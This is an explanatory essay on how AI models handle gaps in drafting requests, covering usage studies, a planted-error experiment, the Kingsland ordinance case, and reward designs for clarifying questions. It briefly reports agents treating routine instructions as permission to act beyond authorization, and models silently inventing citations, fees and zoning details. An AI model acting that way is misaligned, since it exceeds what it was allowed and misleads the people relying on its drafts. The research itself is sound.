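The clinic calculation assumed that the manager catches 30% of unflagged wrong guesses. That figure was a guess, and the case for flagging depends heavily on it. Better evidence comes from records of how people use AI models at work, an experiment with planted mistakes, and a few documents whose errors became public.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

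Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often on harder tasks, but the interruption rate rose more slowly. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can tell to some extent when it is uncertain. That may be right, but harder tasks also tend to be longer, so a model that asked at random intervals might show a similar pattern.

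Anthropic then had Claude sort the reasons behind a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
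| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were about vague requests, but some of the others also involved gaps. A missing password is a fact that only the user has, and a choice between approaches often means the user hasn't decided something yet. In the clinic, the equivalent would be "Should the senior nurse or the medical director approve disposal?" The manager can answer this kind of question quickly, but may pick one of the two even if the decision belongs to somebody else.

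The 32% may include more than the gaps Claude missed, because it combines missing context with corrections, some of which may concern ordinary mistakes. The two columns are also shares of different totals. The 32% and 13% therefore don't show that users fill more gaps on their own initiative than Claude asks about.

The data come from one company's product, which people use mostly for programming. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check them against the sessions because of privacy rules. Nobody checked whether Claude stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic accepts that some questions may have been unnecessary. It also acknowledges that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may have affected how often Claude asked.

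The bigger problem for choosing between guessing and flagging is that these figures don't show when a model fills a gap without saying so. If Claude guesses and the user doesn't object, the session looks the same whether the guess was right or wrong. Agents can also guess wrong about what they are allowed to do. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described agents treating routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorized.

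### Who makes which decisions

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to estimate who makes the decisions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

Separating planning decisions from execution decisions makes sense in programming, where tests can catch many bad execution decisions. It works less well for a written procedure. Asking for instructions on warm refrigerators is a planning decision, and choosing "30 minutes" over "an hour" looks like an execution detail, but staff will have to follow whichever time is chosen. This difference is becoming more important because the share of Claude Code sessions spent on writing and data analysis rose from about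 10% to 20% between October 2025 and April 2026.

Users who knew their subject succeeded more often. Sessions by people whom Claude rated as novices ended in success, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Claude based its ratings partly on how precisely people worded their directions and what they asked it to verify. This is some indirect evidence that leaving fewer gaps helps, but other things experts do well could also explain the difference.

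### Whether people mind the questions

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to clarifying questions and what they do afterwards. They had 180 people use an assistant for everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock or finding an apartment. Each person worked through three scenarios, each with three firm requirements that stayed on the screen and three preferences left open. The assistant asked half the participants about two of the open preferences before answering, and answered the rest straight away.

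Participants who got questions rated the first one 7.7 out of 10 for usefulness on average and the second 8.0, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. They were slightly more satisfied with the assistant than the other group (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt that it understood their needs better.

These were unusually good questions, though. The researchers had a model write 54 candidates and kept the 18 that two members of the team rated most likely to affect the recommendation. Each question offered two options and named a benefit and a drawback of each. Agents working on their own ask worse questions, such as the off-target ones in *PersonaCUABench*. Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which poor questions hindered people's searches. So the experiment is good evidence that people welcome two relevant questions, but little evidence of how they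 would react to ten mediocre ones. Anthropic, which develops agents, argues in *Trustworthy agents* that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the independence that makes it useful.

### People check less after answering a question

Without telling the participants, Zheng and colleagues planted a mistake in two of the three answers each person received, and each mistake broke one of the firm requirements. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the buyer wanted to install it themselves, recommend a lock that suited the reply, and then mention that delivery would take two weeks.

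| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the person named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

The last difference could be chance, but the others were statistically significant. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check. They accepted both good and bad answers more often, by about the same amount, so they were no worse at telling them apart.

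In ordinary use, a question should also improve the answer, but the experiment couldn't show this because the researchers held the number of mistakes constant. On these figures, asking would have to reduce the number of faulty answers by a quarter to keep the number that people accept from rising (0.75 × 52% = 39%). A good question can easily do that for the gap it asks about, but it doesn't prevent mistakes caused by the other gaps in the document.

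People missed mistakes most often in the parts of the answer that the assistant had asked about. They named 23% of the mistakes there, compared with 37% elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may feel a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or may skim a paragraph that visibly follows their wishes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose the clinic manager names her deputy when the model asks. The model then drafts an instruction for staff to call that person and, after 30 minutes without an answer, the medical director. She sees the right name and may not think about the 30 minutes next to it. With the invented figures from before (a guess that is right 80% of the time and a harm of 100 minutes), the clinic loses an average of 15.5 minutes per silent guess if she catches 23% of them, and 12.7 minutes if she catches 37%. A model that asks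 one question therefore has more reason to flag the guesses it makes in the same passage.

Zheng and colleagues suggest showing users which requirements the assistant has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They warn that just marking a whole topic as covered could make people even less likely to look at it again.

### Noticing a guess in a finished draft

At the end of the experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Across both groups, participants said they had noticed the specific problem in 45% of cases and had suspected something in another 23%. When they had noticed the mistake, they kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Suspicion alone made almost no difference, as they kept the paragraph in 90% of cases where they had only suspected a problem and 92% where they had noticed nothing.

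The 45% may be too high, because some people probably heard what the mistake was and then claimed to have noticed it. Mistakes were also fairly easy to notice, since the answers were only about 200 words long and the instructions told people to compare them with the requirements, which were right beside them. But nobody was really going to buy the lock, so people may have looked less carefully than they would when spending real money.

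An unflagged guess in a procedure is harder to spot because it doesn't contradict anything the manager wrote. A small pilot study for the same experiment tested a closer case, a factual error that participants could discover only by opening the source. Each of the 21 participants saw one answer with such an error and one that broke a stated requirement. Six found the broken requirement, and one found the factual error. One in 21 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 24%, so the pilot can't replace the 30% in the clinic formula. But it suggests that 30% is too high for a value the manager has no reason to question, such as the time limit.

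Data from real conversations are consistent with this. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that when Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. The index covers nearly 10,000 conversations, 12.3% of which included such a product, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*.

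That headline overstates the data. People who want a document differ from people who want a chat, and they gave more precise instructions at the start, which may have left less missing context for them to notice. The transcripts also record only what users typed to Claude, so a manager who pasted the procedure into a word processor and corrected the deputy's name there would appear to have checked nothing.

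### Approving without reading

The closest evidence from real use on the approval habit that OpenAI warns about concerns permission to act. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Fatigue could explain this, but Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. They interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning. And users who turn the prompts off aren't approving them unread, because they no longer receive any. To measure approval fatigue directly, researchers would have to include some requests that people ought to refuse, and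 see whether they refuse fewer of them as the number of requests grows.

Problems are also harder to catch in a document. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, while in some other fields checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The manager can't interrupt a draft that arrives all at once, and the problems it causes may not begin until months later.

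The wording of a request probably matters too. The manager can reply "yes" to "I'll have staff escalate after 30 minutes, is that all right?" without thinking, but to answer "How long should staff wait before they escalate?" she has to give a time. Open questions and blanks take longer to deal with, but they are harder to approve by habit.

### An ordinance written from one line

The best-documented recent case of an AI model filling gaps in a real set of rules comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on the city manager's complete ChatGPT history, which the reporter Steven Hsieh obtained through a public records request. In December 2025, the manager wanted rules for data centres, so he found some that another county had proposed and told ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland,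 which took it less than a minute.

That request left out almost everything specific to Kingsland, such as its zoning districts and water rates. Some of this was probably in the city's published code, and only city staff would know the rest. The finished ordinance looked complete. About eleven weeks later, the council passed it 3–0 after one member praised it as "really good work."

*Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) describes an ordinance that referred to a zoning district the city reportedly doesn't have. The city's water superintendent didn't recognise one of the water fees and called another a mistake. The district may have been left over from the other county's rules or invented by ChatGPT. Either way, it acted as a silent default because nothing in the text flagged it for checking.

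Eight weeks after the vote, the city was considering a 90-day suspension. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) quotes a public notice saying that "more work needs to be done", including on how the ordinance fitted the zoning regulations. The council later rescinded the ordinance. The problems can't all be blamed on ChatGPT, since the notice also raised the question of whether the city had skipped procedural steps, which even a perfect draft would not have prevented.

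According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), the city manager told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance and that the city uses a draft as written if it needs no editing. A draft can go through this process and still contain mistakes. In the smart lock experiment, people also reviewed the answers and often missed a broken requirement that was on the screen.

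Another Kingsland document, an anti-discrimination policy, came from a single prompt and was passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Readers tend to notice missing contact details because they know a model can't supply them. To prevent such cases, the AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer make at least one recorded edit, comment or sign-off before anyone approves an AI draft. But the anti-discrimination policy might well have met that standard, since somebody had edited the contact details.

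### Errors that show and errors that don't

In June 2026, a US congresswoman's office submitted a summary of an amendment to a defence bill with a chatbot's label still in the text. The summary went viral (Raw Story, *Backlash as GOP lawmaker doubles down on using AI on bills*, 2026). The congresswoman said her team had used Claude only to check spelling and grammar (Cooper, *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling*, 2026).

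A leftover label isn't an unfilled placeholder, but it is visible in the same way, because anyone can see that it doesn't belong, even without knowing anything about defence. The label was embarrassing, but it couldn't mislead anyone about what the amendment would do. The water fees in Kingsland could mislead people, yet they embarrassed nobody at the time of the vote, and it took someone who knew the city's water charges to recognise the problem.

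Invented legal citations look real, but a reader can look them up. *Federal Judge Removes All Four Lawyers From Case Over Fake AI Citations* (Tjan, 2026) reports that both sides in a Mississippi contract dispute filed documents citing court decisions that didn't exist. The judge cancelled the trial, removed all four lawyers from the case and fined them a total of $8,000. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which governments had similar trouble. A clinic's time limit is harder to check than a citation, because no database lists the limits that clinics have chosen.

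There seems to be no well-documented recent case of an official document taking effect with a model's placeholder still empty. People may fill the blanks before publication, which would favour using placeholders. But models may also leave few blanks, and news outlets wouldn't report an empty line in a small clinic's handbook.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

A mistake becomes a news story only if someone notices it and thinks it's worth reporting. Suppose 1,000 documents contain an empty placeholder and another 1,000 contain an invented deadline. If readers notice 90% of the placeholders and 5% of the deadlines, anyone counting the known cases would conclude that placeholders were 18 times as common (900 to 50), and might tell models to stop leaving them.

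The less visible kind can take a lot of work to find, as it did in Kingsland. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Only Kingsland handed over a full chat history, which makes it possible to compare what the city manager asked for with what the council passed. But one city isn't enough to tell how often this happens elsewhere. The other governments might be more careful, or just less forthcoming.

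Usage data come from a much larger sample but have a similar limitation. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happens after a session, including whether anyone uses the result. Even a follow-up survey would miss some harm, because the manager can't report a wrong time limit that she still believes is right. The nurse who waits 30 minutes beside a warm refrigerator may not report a problem either, since she followed the procedure.

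## Training models to ask when the answer matters

The clinic manager can't report an invented time limit that she believes is right, and the people who rate AI models' replies have a similar problem. Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A rater comparing a finished refrigerator procedure with the question "Who is your deputy?" will probably find the procedure more helpful. She doesn't work at the clinic, so she can't tell that it names the wrong nurse.

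### Why ratings can favour a guess

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues suggested two reasons why this kind of training discourages questions in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024). Raters usually judge one reply at a time, so they never see the better answer that a question would have led to. They also can't reliably infer what the original user wanted, so a wrong assumption may look fine to them.

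Both reasons are conjectures, but the behaviour is real. Herlihy and colleagues ran an AI classifier on 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it labelled more than 23% of them severely underspecified. GPT-4 tended to answer even those directly. An instruction to ask clarifying questions when appropriate improved results with simulated users, though the benefit faded as the requests became more complete.

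Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, also suspected that the ratings were at fault, and changed what the ratings measure. Suppose three people ask "Who played Annie?", each with a different film in mind. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 1/3. If the model asks which film they mean and then answers each person correctly, its clarifying question scores 3/3. A tie goes to the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions. The study used simulated users in place of the three people.

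On three small models, this method produced questions that led to better answers than a conventional reward model did. The answers scored between 32.8 and 36.5 out of 100 for matching what users expected, compared with 28.3 to 30.9 for the conventional reward model.

Teaching a model when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time. Asking equally often but at random would have matched them 52.1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the training rewards questions that improve the answer, and a small model can't always use the user's clarification of an ambiguous question. Still, a separate classifier reached 59.0% agreement.

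### Scoring only the final answer

If training scores the whole conversation, a question can earn credit through the better answer that follows it. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, put explicit prices on this in a shopping game, where the model has to work out which item a customer means. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1:

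average reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

With two possible jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right one earns 0.9. With this scoring, such a question is worth asking whenever a guess would be right less than 95% of the time.

Without training on when to ask, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that didn't need one and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. It would have scored higher by never asking. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else, which clarified nothing.

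Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically teach a model to ask when the answer matters. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same request several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Every step in an attempt gets the same credit, so a redundant question is reinforced as much as the useful one before it. If the model rarely asks, there are also few questions to reinforce.

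In this game, GRPO did no better than training the model to imitate a program that knew the right item and asked only the questions needed to identify it. Imitation scored 0.938. The best reinforcement method scored 0.940 by leaving the question-writing model unchanged and training only a small component to choose between asking and answering. But the game makes that choice easy, because the model gets a list of possible items and can tell that no question is needed when the list has only one.

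*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) describes a coding assistant that also separates deciding whether to ask from writing the questions. A classifier labels each request as clear or unclear, and a second model writes questions for the unclear ones. Students with some coding experience preferred these questions to an untrained model's in 68% of comparisons for precision and focus. However, every request in the test was vague, so the test couldn't show whether the assistant asks unnecessary questions.

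### Rewarding an informative reply

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that adds two rewards to the usual score for the final answer. One is for what the model asks, and the other is for whether it asks.

Their main test, PACIFIC, has questions about financial tables. A user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. During training, GPT-4o plays the user and knows which year she means. CIGAsk scores a clarifying question in four steps:

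1. The model asks its question and the simulated user replies.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer given the whole conversation.
3. The frozen copy estimates it again with the user's reply deleted.
4. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Before multiplying, the system limits the logarithm to between −0.5 and 2.

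For illustration, suppose the frozen copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.4 without the user's reply and 0.9 after she replies "as of December 31, 2019". The logarithm of 0.9/0.4 is 0.81, so the question earns 0.24. If the model had asked for "more context" and the user had just repeated herself, the probability would have stayed at 0.4 and the question would have earned nothing.

The other reward depends on labels that say which requests are ambiguous. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 if it asks at least one question and loses 0.3 if it asks none. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets 0 for answering directly. For the ambiguous request about the loss carryforward, the rewards add up like this:

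| What the model does | Final answer | Informative reply | Asking or not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 1.54 |
| Guesses correctly without asking | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asks for "more context", then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Guesses wrongly without asking | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The real system rescales the reward for informative replies separately before adding it to the other rewards, so the totals show which behaviour earns more reward but not how much more. A lucky guess still earns more than a vague question followed by a wrong answer.

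The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show what each reward contributes. The answer score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one.

| Version of the model | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, free to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
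| Rewarded for answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answers and informative replies | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answers and asking when ambiguous | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When only its answers were scored, the model asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions, although asking would often have helped. Most of the increase in asking came from the labels. Rewarding informative replies mainly made the model's questions more useful.

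The 26.0% in the last row is a bigger problem than it looks because only about 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Out of every 100 requests, CIGAsk would ask for clarification on about 14 that need it and 22 that don't, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. A clinic manager might well turn such a feature off. Google's Gemma-2-9B did much better when trained with the same method, asking for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. The method therefore doesn't always lead to over-asking, but each result comes from a single training run, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

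Freezing the copy that does the scoring also helped. When the model in training scored its own questions instead, it asked on only 23.3% of ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 0.607.

The quality of the simulated user also affected how often the model learned to ask. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4o as the simulated user, the trained model asked on 46.2% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%. In a check of eight cases, the small simulator's reply matched the user's real intention only once. When the reply is wrong, a good question gets little or no reward, so the model learns to ask less.

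### Comparing asking with going ahead

CIGAsk rewards a reply for making the right answer more likely, even though the model might have got it right anyway. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures a question by how much better the whole task goes than if the agent had carried on without asking. In the paper's example, an agent has to choose between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about her but doesn't help with the choice, whereas asking when she has to arrive could settle it.

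This is the value-of-information idea again, but for the agent as it is. An ideal agent would always use the answer well, while a real one may ignore it. CLEAT estimates the value as follows:

1. A separate, unchanging model lists up to six details that might be missing.
2. From the same point in the conversation, and with the same hidden goal for the user, the agent tries the task five times. It goes ahead as usual in two attempts, first asks about the most promising detail in two, and first asks about another detail in one.
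3. The value of a question is the average score of the attempts that began with it, minus the average score of those that went ahead.
4. A small network, the controller, learns to predict these values, and the agent learns from the scores of the individual attempts.
5. The system repeats this as the agent improves, because a better agent may make more of an answer, or no longer need it.

In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value, as long as that value is above zero. Suppose the model books a suitable flight in one of two attempts when it goes ahead without asking, and in both attempts when it first asks about the arrival time. The question is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An estimate from two attempts each way is very noisy, so the controller has to average over many conversations.

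On IN3, a test of whether agents recognise vague instructions, CLEAT asked a question on 85.6% of the vague ones and had a judgement accuracy of 83.95%. The ask rate covers only vague instructions, while judgement accuracy also covers complete ones, where the agent should go ahead without asking. An agent that asked about every instruction would have a perfect ask rate but could still have low judgement accuracy.

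Huang and colleagues don't give a separate rate of over-asking, but the two figures limit its range. CLEAT would have asked needlessly on about 18% of the complete instructions if half of all the instructions were vague, and on about 23% if 80% were vague. So it probably over-asks a fair amount too. Its scoring does little to discourage this, because questions lose points only if the test sets a penalty, although they do use up some of the limited number of turns.

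The untrained model, Qwen3-4B, had a judgement accuracy of 65.74%. Ordinary GRPO barely changed this (66.05%), while training on demonstrations raised it to 77.47%. CLEAT also did better than an untrained model more than three times the size, which scored 70.06%.

Asking at the right time didn't always get CLEAT all the missing information. It recovered 67.58% of the missing details in the vague instructions, weighted by importance, compared with 54.26% for the untrained model. In AskMind, a test of questions with missing information, CLEAT resolved every missing point in only 34.87% of tasks.

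Another weakness is that the list of missing details is fixed. If the model that writes the list leaves out the deputy, the controller can't suggest asking about her, though the agent can still ask on its own.

In an example from *CLEAT*, someone asks for a program that averages a column in a table but doesn't say which one. In one attempt, the untrained agent wrote a program that always used the first column. The trained agent wrote one that lets the user choose a column by name. This handled the gap without a question, much as a marked blank does in a procedure. The trained agent may have less need to ask about the column because going ahead already works well.

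### A limited number of questions

Each question takes time, so a model also has to choose the best few. M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this for image descriptions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between one and fifteen of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model got one question per hidden detail. It then wrote a full description, and the reward was the share of hidden details in it:

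reward = hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details

If the researchers hid four details and the final description included three of them, the reward was 0.75. Any description with those three details earned the same reward, however it was worded.

With a simulated user who answered every question, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the training improved the model's questions and left its guesses about the same.

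The trained model also asked longer questions and got longer answers. In the tests where the model could decide when to stop, M R and colleagues found that training raised recovery by 45 to 58 percentage points. The advantage shrank to 6 to 17 points when they adjusted for the number of questions and the total length of the text. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because a good question often gets a fuller answer, but it suggests that much of the improvement came with more reading and writing for the user.

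This model had the opposite problem to CIGAsk. When it could decide when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 points fewer of the hidden details. That isn't very surprising, since it never made that decision during training. Every training request also had something missing, so the model couldn't learn that some requests need no questions.

The researchers tried training with simulated impatient users, who might stop answering at any point. They hoped the model would learn to ask its most valuable questions first, but the training showed no clear benefit. When tested with impatient users, the model trained on them recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained on patient users.

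Results with real people were more encouraging. In 456 rounds with 76 participants, each person looked at a picture, described it, and answered the model's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, versus 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The final images were also slightly closer to the originals. People may have stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough.

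The participants could see the picture throughout, so they could look up the answer to nearly every question, which wouldn't be possible for a decision the clinic hadn't made yet.

### What would have to change for drafting

These methods would need a different reward to train a model that writes procedures. What follows is mostly inference, since none of the teams above trained such a model, but Zhang and colleagues make part of the case. They point out that besides asking or giving one answer, a model can, for example, list several answers or decline to answer, and that future work might combine these options with questions.

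CIGAsk needs one correct answer whose probability it can measure, but two clinics can have different procedures that both work. If one clinic's finished document were used as the correct answer, the model could be rewarded for asking about heading style as well as about the deputy, since either reply could make the exact text more likely, even though only the deputy matters to the nurse.

The reward that M R and colleagues used fits drafting better. A developer could take finished procedures, hide details such as the deputy, the time limit and the approver, and reward a model for recovering them. Each detail would need a weight, so that recovering the deputy counted for more than recovering the document's title.

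But this reward would still discourage placeholders. A marked blank recovers no hidden detail, so it scores 0, the same as a wrong name. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so training would push the model to replace its blanks with guesses, even poor ones. A guess flagged as an assumption scores the same as an unflagged one, so training also wouldn't teach the model to mention the gaps it recognises.

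One alternative is to base the reward on what each response costs the clinic. With the invented figures from the earlier calculation, in minutes lost, the rewards for the missing deputy would be:

| Response | Model's guess is right | Model's guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Silent default | 0 | −70.6 |
| Stated assumption | −1 | −22.6 |
| Placeholder | −5 | −5 |
| Clarifying question | −6 | −6 |

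A model trained on these numbers should learn to fill the gap silently only above the 98% threshold. Between about 81% and 98% it should state an assumption, and below that it should leave a blank. It would never ask, because a question always takes a minute longer than a blank.

That last result depends on the assumption that 5% of blanks stay empty. If 10% did, a blank would count as 7 minutes lost, and the model would learn to ask whenever it was less than about 77% sure. A developer who trained a model this way would therefore build a guess about managers into its behaviour.

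Decisions that haven't been made yet need different treatment, because there is no hidden detail for the model to recover. If no approver has been chosen, any name the model presents as settled should count as wrong. Developers would have to include such gaps on purpose and label them, and the simulated user would sometimes have to reply "we haven't decided". CIGAsk would give that reply little or no credit because it doesn't make any particular answer more likely, even though it lets the model stop guessing and mark the decision as open.

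The labels would also have to apply to individual gaps. CIGAsk labels a whole request as ambiguous or clear, and a single question of any kind earns the bonus. In a procedure with three material gaps, the model could earn the bonus by asking about something unrelated to them, such as the typeface.

Any reward for flags also encourages a model to use too many. If blanks and notes carried little penalty, a model could leave the temperature range blank instead of looking it up, or attach a note to every sentence. The training set would need to include complete requests, on which unnecessary flags lose points. The penalty for each flag should also rise with the number already in the draft, because the manager gives each one less attention as the number grows.

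CLEAT's comparison could be extended in the same way. For one request, the model could try asking first, as well as writing a draft with a silent guess, one with a stated assumption and one with a blank. A simulated nurse could then follow each resulting procedure while the manager is away. This would apply Zhang and colleagues' idea of judging a reply by what happens later, but the person affected would not have taken part in the conversation. It would work only if the simulated nurse made realistic mistakes, because a nurse who always noticed a wrong name would train the model to treat silent guesses as harmless.

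## How to test gap handling in drafted procedures

A clinic choosing a drafting tool, or a developer training one, would want to know how it handles gaps in a procedure. There seems to be no published test of this, but most of the parts needed to build one exist. Researchers have worked out how to remove details from complete requests, add controls and score the questions a model asks. They have also tried automatic checks on code, research papers and financial reports. Applying these methods to written procedures is a new proposal, as are the five labels for drafts and the count of leftover blanks.

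### Building the requests

1. Take a finished procedure and list its thresholds, steps, names and time limits.
2. Write a drafting request that includes everything on the list. This complete request is the control.
3. Write a second version that leaves out one item, such as the time limit for calling the next person.
4. Record the missing item, its true value, whether the model could look it up, and whether it is material. Keep this record away from the model.
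5. Have the model draft from both versions, starting a new conversation each time.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) keeps a similar record for coding and database tasks, each with three to five planted gaps. It bans visible holes such as "[REDACTED]", because a real request wouldn't show where something is missing. *AM-Bench* also compares the two versions to see what information remains. If the clinic's request still includes "once Priya has had 30 minutes to reply", the time limit isn't missing.

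*SOP-Bench* (2025) has industrial procedures with graded responses, from a warning to closing an account. *How2Everything* has 351,162 procedures from the web and is a good source of steps and thresholds to remove. It excludes procedures that depend on specific named entities, so a clinic's own handbook would be a better source of deputies.

Finished procedures can have gaps too. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval, which leaves some doubt about an expense of exactly $250. The tester should resolve such gaps before using a finished procedure as a control, or a model could lose marks for correctly flagging one.

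The disposal decision isn't a deleted fact, so the tester should record that nobody has chosen an approver and have whoever plays the manager say so when asked.

Trinh and colleagues reject gaps that an experienced developer could guess, such as a default of three retries. That suits a test of whether a model asks for missing information, but a drafting test should keep some guessable and trivial gaps. If every gap needed a flag, a model could do well by flagging everything.

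### Deciding which gaps are material

For some tasks, a computer can work out whether a missing fact matters. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, in which only the user knows certain facts. They measure the importance of a fact by its regret:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

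When a planner doesn't know a fact, even the safest plan risks a loss, unless the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be. In one task, learning that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the best routes. Learning that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 sounds just as important but doesn't change them. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a "twin" of the first. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so their choice of questions was only slightly better than indiscriminate.

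No computer can calculate the best refrigerator procedure. *LHAW* sorts gaps by how repeated attempts end, which also requires a result that a computer can check. The method in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) is easier to adapt. For each undecided point in a programming task, a model writes two programs that are meant to differ only on that point. Mitsui keeps a test input only if the two programs give different results on it.

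A tester could write one procedure with a 30-minute limit and one with an hour, then look for an incident in which they lead to different actions. If the manager hasn't answered after 45 minutes, the nurse goes to the medical director under the first procedure but keeps waiting under the second, so the gap is material. The tester could pair the deputy's missing name with a similar gap that is immaterial, such as the missing name of the procedure's author in the footer. The author's name wouldn't affect what the nurse does in any incident.

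A gap's label can depend on the rest of the procedure. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference by itself but did once the planner knew the other hidden facts. So before reading any drafts, the tester should judge each gap with the rest of the procedure filled in.

### Ten drafts and their scores

The tester gives each draft from an incomplete request one of five labels: silent default, stated assumption, placeholder, question or omission. "Contact the appropriate person" counts as an omission because it names nobody. If the model states an assumption only in the chat, the tester should record that, since the nurse won't see it.

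These are invented results for ten drafts of the refrigerator procedure. All ten requests include the temperature range. A flag is needless if it is about something the request already specifies.

| Draft | Missing from the request | Model's response | Needless flags | After one round of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deputy's name | Silent default: senior nurse | 0 | Wrong |
| 2 | Deputy's name | Placeholder | 1 | Filled |
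| 3 | Time limit | Silent default: 30 minutes | 0 | Right |
| 4 | Time limit | Stated assumption: one hour | 2 | Corrected |
| 5 | Where to move the vaccines | Question | 0 | Answered |
| 6 | Where to move the vaccines | Omission | 0 | Still missing |
| 7 | Who approves disposal (undecided) | Placeholder | 0 | Still blank |
| 8 | Who approves disposal (undecided) | Silent default: the manager | 0 | Wrong |
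| 9 | Nothing | – | 0 | – |
| 10 | Nothing | – | 3 | – |

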